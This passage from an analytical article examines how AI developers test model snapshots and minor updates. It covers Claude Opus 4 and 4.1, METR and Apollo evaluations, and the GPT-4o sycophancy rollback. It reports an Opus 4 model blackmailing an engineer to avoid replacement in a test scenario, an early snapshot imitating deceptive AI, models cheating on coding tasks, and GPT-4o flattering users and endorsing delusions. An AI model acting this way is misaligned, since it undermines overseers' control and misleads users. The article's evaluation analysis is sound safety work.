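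Anthropic then repeated some of its own tests. In one, the system prompt asked the model to sell sham medical products through a medical advice app. The early snapshots complied in almost every case, while the final Opus 4 complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models. Anthropic also reports that the final model very rarely helps with the more extreme requests, and generally only when the user has written part of the model's answer for it.

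Another fault came from the pre-training data, which included about 150,000 transcripts from Anthropic's published experiments on deceptive AI. An early checkpoint sometimes behaved as if it were the fictional model in those transcripts. Extra training removed most of this behavior, but Anthropic could no longer rely on the related tests it had used on earlier models, because this model had seen the material. Further training can therefore invalidate a test as well as its old results.

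Anthropic did not have Apollo repeat its tests on the final model. Based on its own automated tests of similar scenarios, it believed the model would now behave roughly like other models on the market. In *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter found it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received such a warning and then did not hire it again for the final version. The commenter liked the system card overall and thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable precautions. *Notes on Claude 4 System Card* likewise suggests that a second outside assessment would have been nearly as valuable as the first, because one obvious fault can hide subtler ones.

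Anthropic's inference is plausible. In most of its tests, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", so a model that no longer obeys every system prompt should do much better on them. But Anthropic thought the earlier model's excessive obedience explained the findings "largely but not entirely", and only repeating the tests could have shown how much of the problem remained. That would probably have taken less work than the first round, because Apollo had already built the scenarios. The final model also still had other worrying tendencies. In 84% of runs of one artificial scenario, it tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

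### Short assessments for small updates

Claude Opus 4.1 followed in August 2025. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) has 22 pages, compared with 124 for the original card. Anthropic's policy did not require a new assessment, because Opus 4.1 had not reached either limit of the fourfold-or-six-months rule, but the company still ran a smaller set of automated tests. It left out the trials with human participants, the expert red-teaming and new tests by government institutes, and it tested single harmful requests only in English.

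| Test | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to clearly harmful requests | 97.27% | 98.76% |
| Creative biology (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Second long virology task (0 to 1) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Hacking puzzles solved, out of 35 | 16 | 18 |
| Hard software problems solved, out of 42 | 16.6 | 18.4 |
| Cheating on coding tasks that tempt models to cheat | 9% | 12% |

These results fit Anthropic's claim that the changes were small, though they don't prove the two versions are equivalent. For example, the creative biology scores each have a margin of 0.09, so they allow for a real improvement of more than 0.1. Anthropic also noted that the new version might be slightly more likely to cheat when writing code. But it cooperated about 25% less often in simulated conversations about serious misuse.

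Omitting the human trials for Opus 4.1 was probably acceptable. The model kept the stronger protections that Anthropic had introduced for Opus 4, so a slightly greater ability to help novices would not have changed the decision. The only remaining question was whether Opus 4.1 had come close to the next danger level, and Opus 4 had been far below it. If Anthropic had wanted to release Opus 4.1 with weaker protections, the Opus 4 trial would have been poor evidence, because Opus 4 had come so close to the limit for those protections.

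The addendum also shows why a developer should test the original model again. In the May card, Opus 4 gave harmless answers to 98.43% of harmful requests. On the updated, English-only set, the rate was 97.27%, although the model's weights were the same. Someone comparing Opus 4.1's new score with Opus 4's May score would have concluded that Opus 4.1 was barely safer, but on the same prompts it gave less than half as many harmful answers as Opus 4 (1.24% instead of 2.73%).

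While repeating the tests, Anthropic also found a mistake in the original card. The card had reported that Opus 4 cheated on 5% of a set of impossible coding tasks when told not to, but the true figure was 19%. Opus 4.1 cheated on 18%, which would have looked much worse next to the old number. If Anthropic had relied only on the policy and run no tests, the error might have gone unnoticed for longer.

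Some releases had even less public documentation. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. That may be a good reason to skip tests for new catastrophic abilities, but not tests of refusals, which can get worse in a model of any size. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro shortly before without a model card. Fortune (2025) reports that Google said it had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming", but a week later it had published none. Unpublished tests can inform the developer's own decision, but outsiders can't judge whether the results apply to the model they are using.

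### Comparisons between models in 2026

Anthropic's 2026 system cards for smaller upgrades are no longer short (the one for Opus 4.8 has 244 pages), but their main argument about catastrophic risk still depends on comparing the new model with one the company has already assessed. In May 2026 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.8 did not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model, and a month later it reached a similar conclusion about Sonnet 5. This reliance on earlier assessments is broader than it was for Opus 4.1, because the stronger model need not be the one the new version was made from.

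The result of such a comparison depends on the reference model. Anthropic rated Sonnet 5's alignment risk as very low, but higher than that of earlier Sonnet models. A release can therefore add nothing to the company's overall risk and still be riskier than the version its customers used before.

In September, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 mainly with Mythos 5.1, which it had released three weeks earlier. In biology, they differed only modestly, and Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that made Anthropic think Mythos 5.1 could not help create novel weapons. In AI research, Opus 5.5 was as good as Mythos 5.1 or slightly better. For alignment, the company relied on its August Risk Report and kept the overall rating at "low".

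Anthropic tested Opus 5.5's safeguards rather than assuming they would carry over in the same way, and it found changes in both directions. Compared with Opus 5, Opus 5.5 handled long conversations about biological weapons better but did worse on surveillance and influence campaigns. When it worked as an agent without the extra safeguards of the public product, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A developer that had reused the refusal results along with the biology results would have missed this.

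Small improvements between models can still add up. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, writes that Anthropic decides mostly by intuition whether a slightly better model has crossed a threshold, although he thinks these decisions usually turn out well. In one exercise, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 to design modified bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken the teams 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, which was only seven weeks older. None of the designs scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. But he wanted to know what number would have changed Anthropic's mind, which a limit set before the test would make clear. He also doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in advance.

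### Early access for outside evaluators

METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2, which it calls "Model 3 Early" in another report. It dates its observations to 23 September 2026, nearly seven weeks before the release on 9 November. METR found the snapshot substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. It thought the snapshot probably could not fully automate AI research, but was less certain of this.

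The first finding probably applies to the release, because a few more weeks of training seldom remove an ability. The second is weaker evidence, since those weeks might have added one. In general, the longer training continues after a test finds no dangerous ability in a checkpoint, the less that result shows about the released model. Shortly before the release, METR also published a broader assessment of Anthropic's AI research, based on much more internal information. METR refers readers to that assessment for its fuller view.

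The older model in METR's comparisons is sometimes an unreleased version too. On 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, Claude Mythos 5 generally beat an early checkpoint of its predecessor, Mythos Preview. If the released Mythos Preview was better than that checkpoint, the gain between the two releases was smaller than the test suggests. METR could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities from these tasks alone, so it also considered past trends and information from Anthropic.

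Outside evaluators depend on the developer for much of this information. For Mythos 5.1, METR's main evidence included scores on 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR drafted its own summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic could review and edit them before METR approved the final text. These evaluations add expertise and a second judgement, but they aren't independent tests of the final weights.

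### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini

A positive result on a pre-release version can be useful, as OpenAI's experience with Astra shows. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity before launch, and wrote at the time that it planned to give the most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers first. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, by the time it released GPT-6 Astra it had strengthened the protections against harmful hacking and tightened security around internal use, including by encrypting checkpoints. Encryption makes sense because someone who stole an unreleased checkpoint might get most of the model's ability without the product's filters.

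The public also doesn't get the configuration with the highest test scores. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that OpenAI measured the top hacking scores without the released product's safeguards. Such scores are appropriate for judging what an attacker might do with stolen weights or a successful jailbreak, but they would overstate what an ordinary user can do and don't show whether the safeguards work.

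Google organises its documentation partly by model family. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised one detailed technical report per family, while the shorter model cards could change as it revised a model. The separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers dangerous capabilities in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment.

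One report per model family is reasonable for the architecture and pre-training, which later versions share. It is less suitable for propensities, which can change a lot between snapshots, as they did in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so readers need to know which snapshot each result comes from.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and made it far too eager to please. This is the best-documented case of a developer having to withdraw a small update that had passed its tests.

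OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each one, it typically tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. The April update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward during reinforcement learning for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up.

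Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early explanation was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose training compares two answers to a user with a bad business plan:

| Answer | Score on the main signal | Score on signals that favour agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 |
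| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The honest answer scores higher when only the main signal counts, and it still does, by 0.725 to 0.645, if one change gives 15% of the weight to the other signals. A second change of the same size would also look harmless by itself. But if both go into the same model, the other signals have 30% of the weight and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.65, which testing each change separately can't reveal.

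OpenAI tested the combined model. Automated evaluations of its behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes topics such as suicide and health. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk internally for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than these impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

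The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints that the model praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the problem without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

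That first account blamed an overemphasis on short-term feedback but gave few details. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had criticised it as "relatively thin". He welcomed the longer explanation and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- Problems such as deception, hallucination and unsuitable personality can now block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative.
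- Sycophancy tests become part of the release process.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Hands-on testing by experts counts for more in the decision.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

These changes address the causes fairly well. The most important is letting a tester's impression block a release, because the problem arose partly from OpenAI having a warning but no rule for acting on it. The added sycophancy test helps catch that fault if it recurs, but not other, unexpected faults. OpenAI already had both versions of the model, so it could have used model diffing, which might have shown the change before release.

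This update would not have met most of the reassessment triggers in developers' safety frameworks, since it made the model no better at hacking or biology. The old assessment of GPT-4o's dangerous abilities was probably still valid, and repeating it would not have revealed the problem. Because OpenAI controlled the weights and had kept the previous version, it could undo the mistake within days, unlike a developer that releases its weights openly.

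### What developers disclose

Developers differ in how precisely they identify the weights they tested.

| Release | Weights tested | What the developer or evaluator disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Several snapshots, helpful-only versions and the final candidate | Results come from the final model unless the card specifies otherwise, and Apollo's tests used only an early snapshot |
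| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | In the blackmail test, models still in training | They were "extremely similar, but not identical" to the released models |
| Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | A near-final checkpoint | All the evaluations in the card used it |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | In METR's test, an early snapshot | METR published the date of its observations and the snapshot's name |

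xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states clearly, in one sentence, that xAI tested a "near-final" checkpoint, so this disclosure takes little effort. But readers can't tell from "near-final" whether the last changes fixed a formatting problem or altered the model's refusals. The card would be more useful if it described the later training and reported a few repeat tests on the released model, especially the refusal tests.

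Anthropic's May 2025 card comes closest to this. The company generally repeated its evaluations on each snapshot and presented final results by default, so readers can treat Apollo's findings as an exception. Few other developers could publish such an account without revealing how badly their early versions behaved. Revealing this is a disadvantage for the company, but without those details, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that Apollo had not tested the final model.

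A card can also become outdated after release. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected it and noted, among other things, that the earlier text had described the initial version of one set of safeguards. Such a changelog lets readers see which description applied when. OpenAI had no equivalent for the April update to GPT-4o. It expected the change to be subtle and didn't actively announce it, and later admitted that its release notes contained too little information.

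A company that builds on a hosted model therefore can't assume that the model behaves the same just because its product name hasn't changed. It can protect itself by choosing a fixed snapshot where the developer offers one, and by regularly repeating a small set of its own tests. The hospital supplier in the earlier example avoids this problem because the file on the hospital's server changes only when the supplier replaces it.
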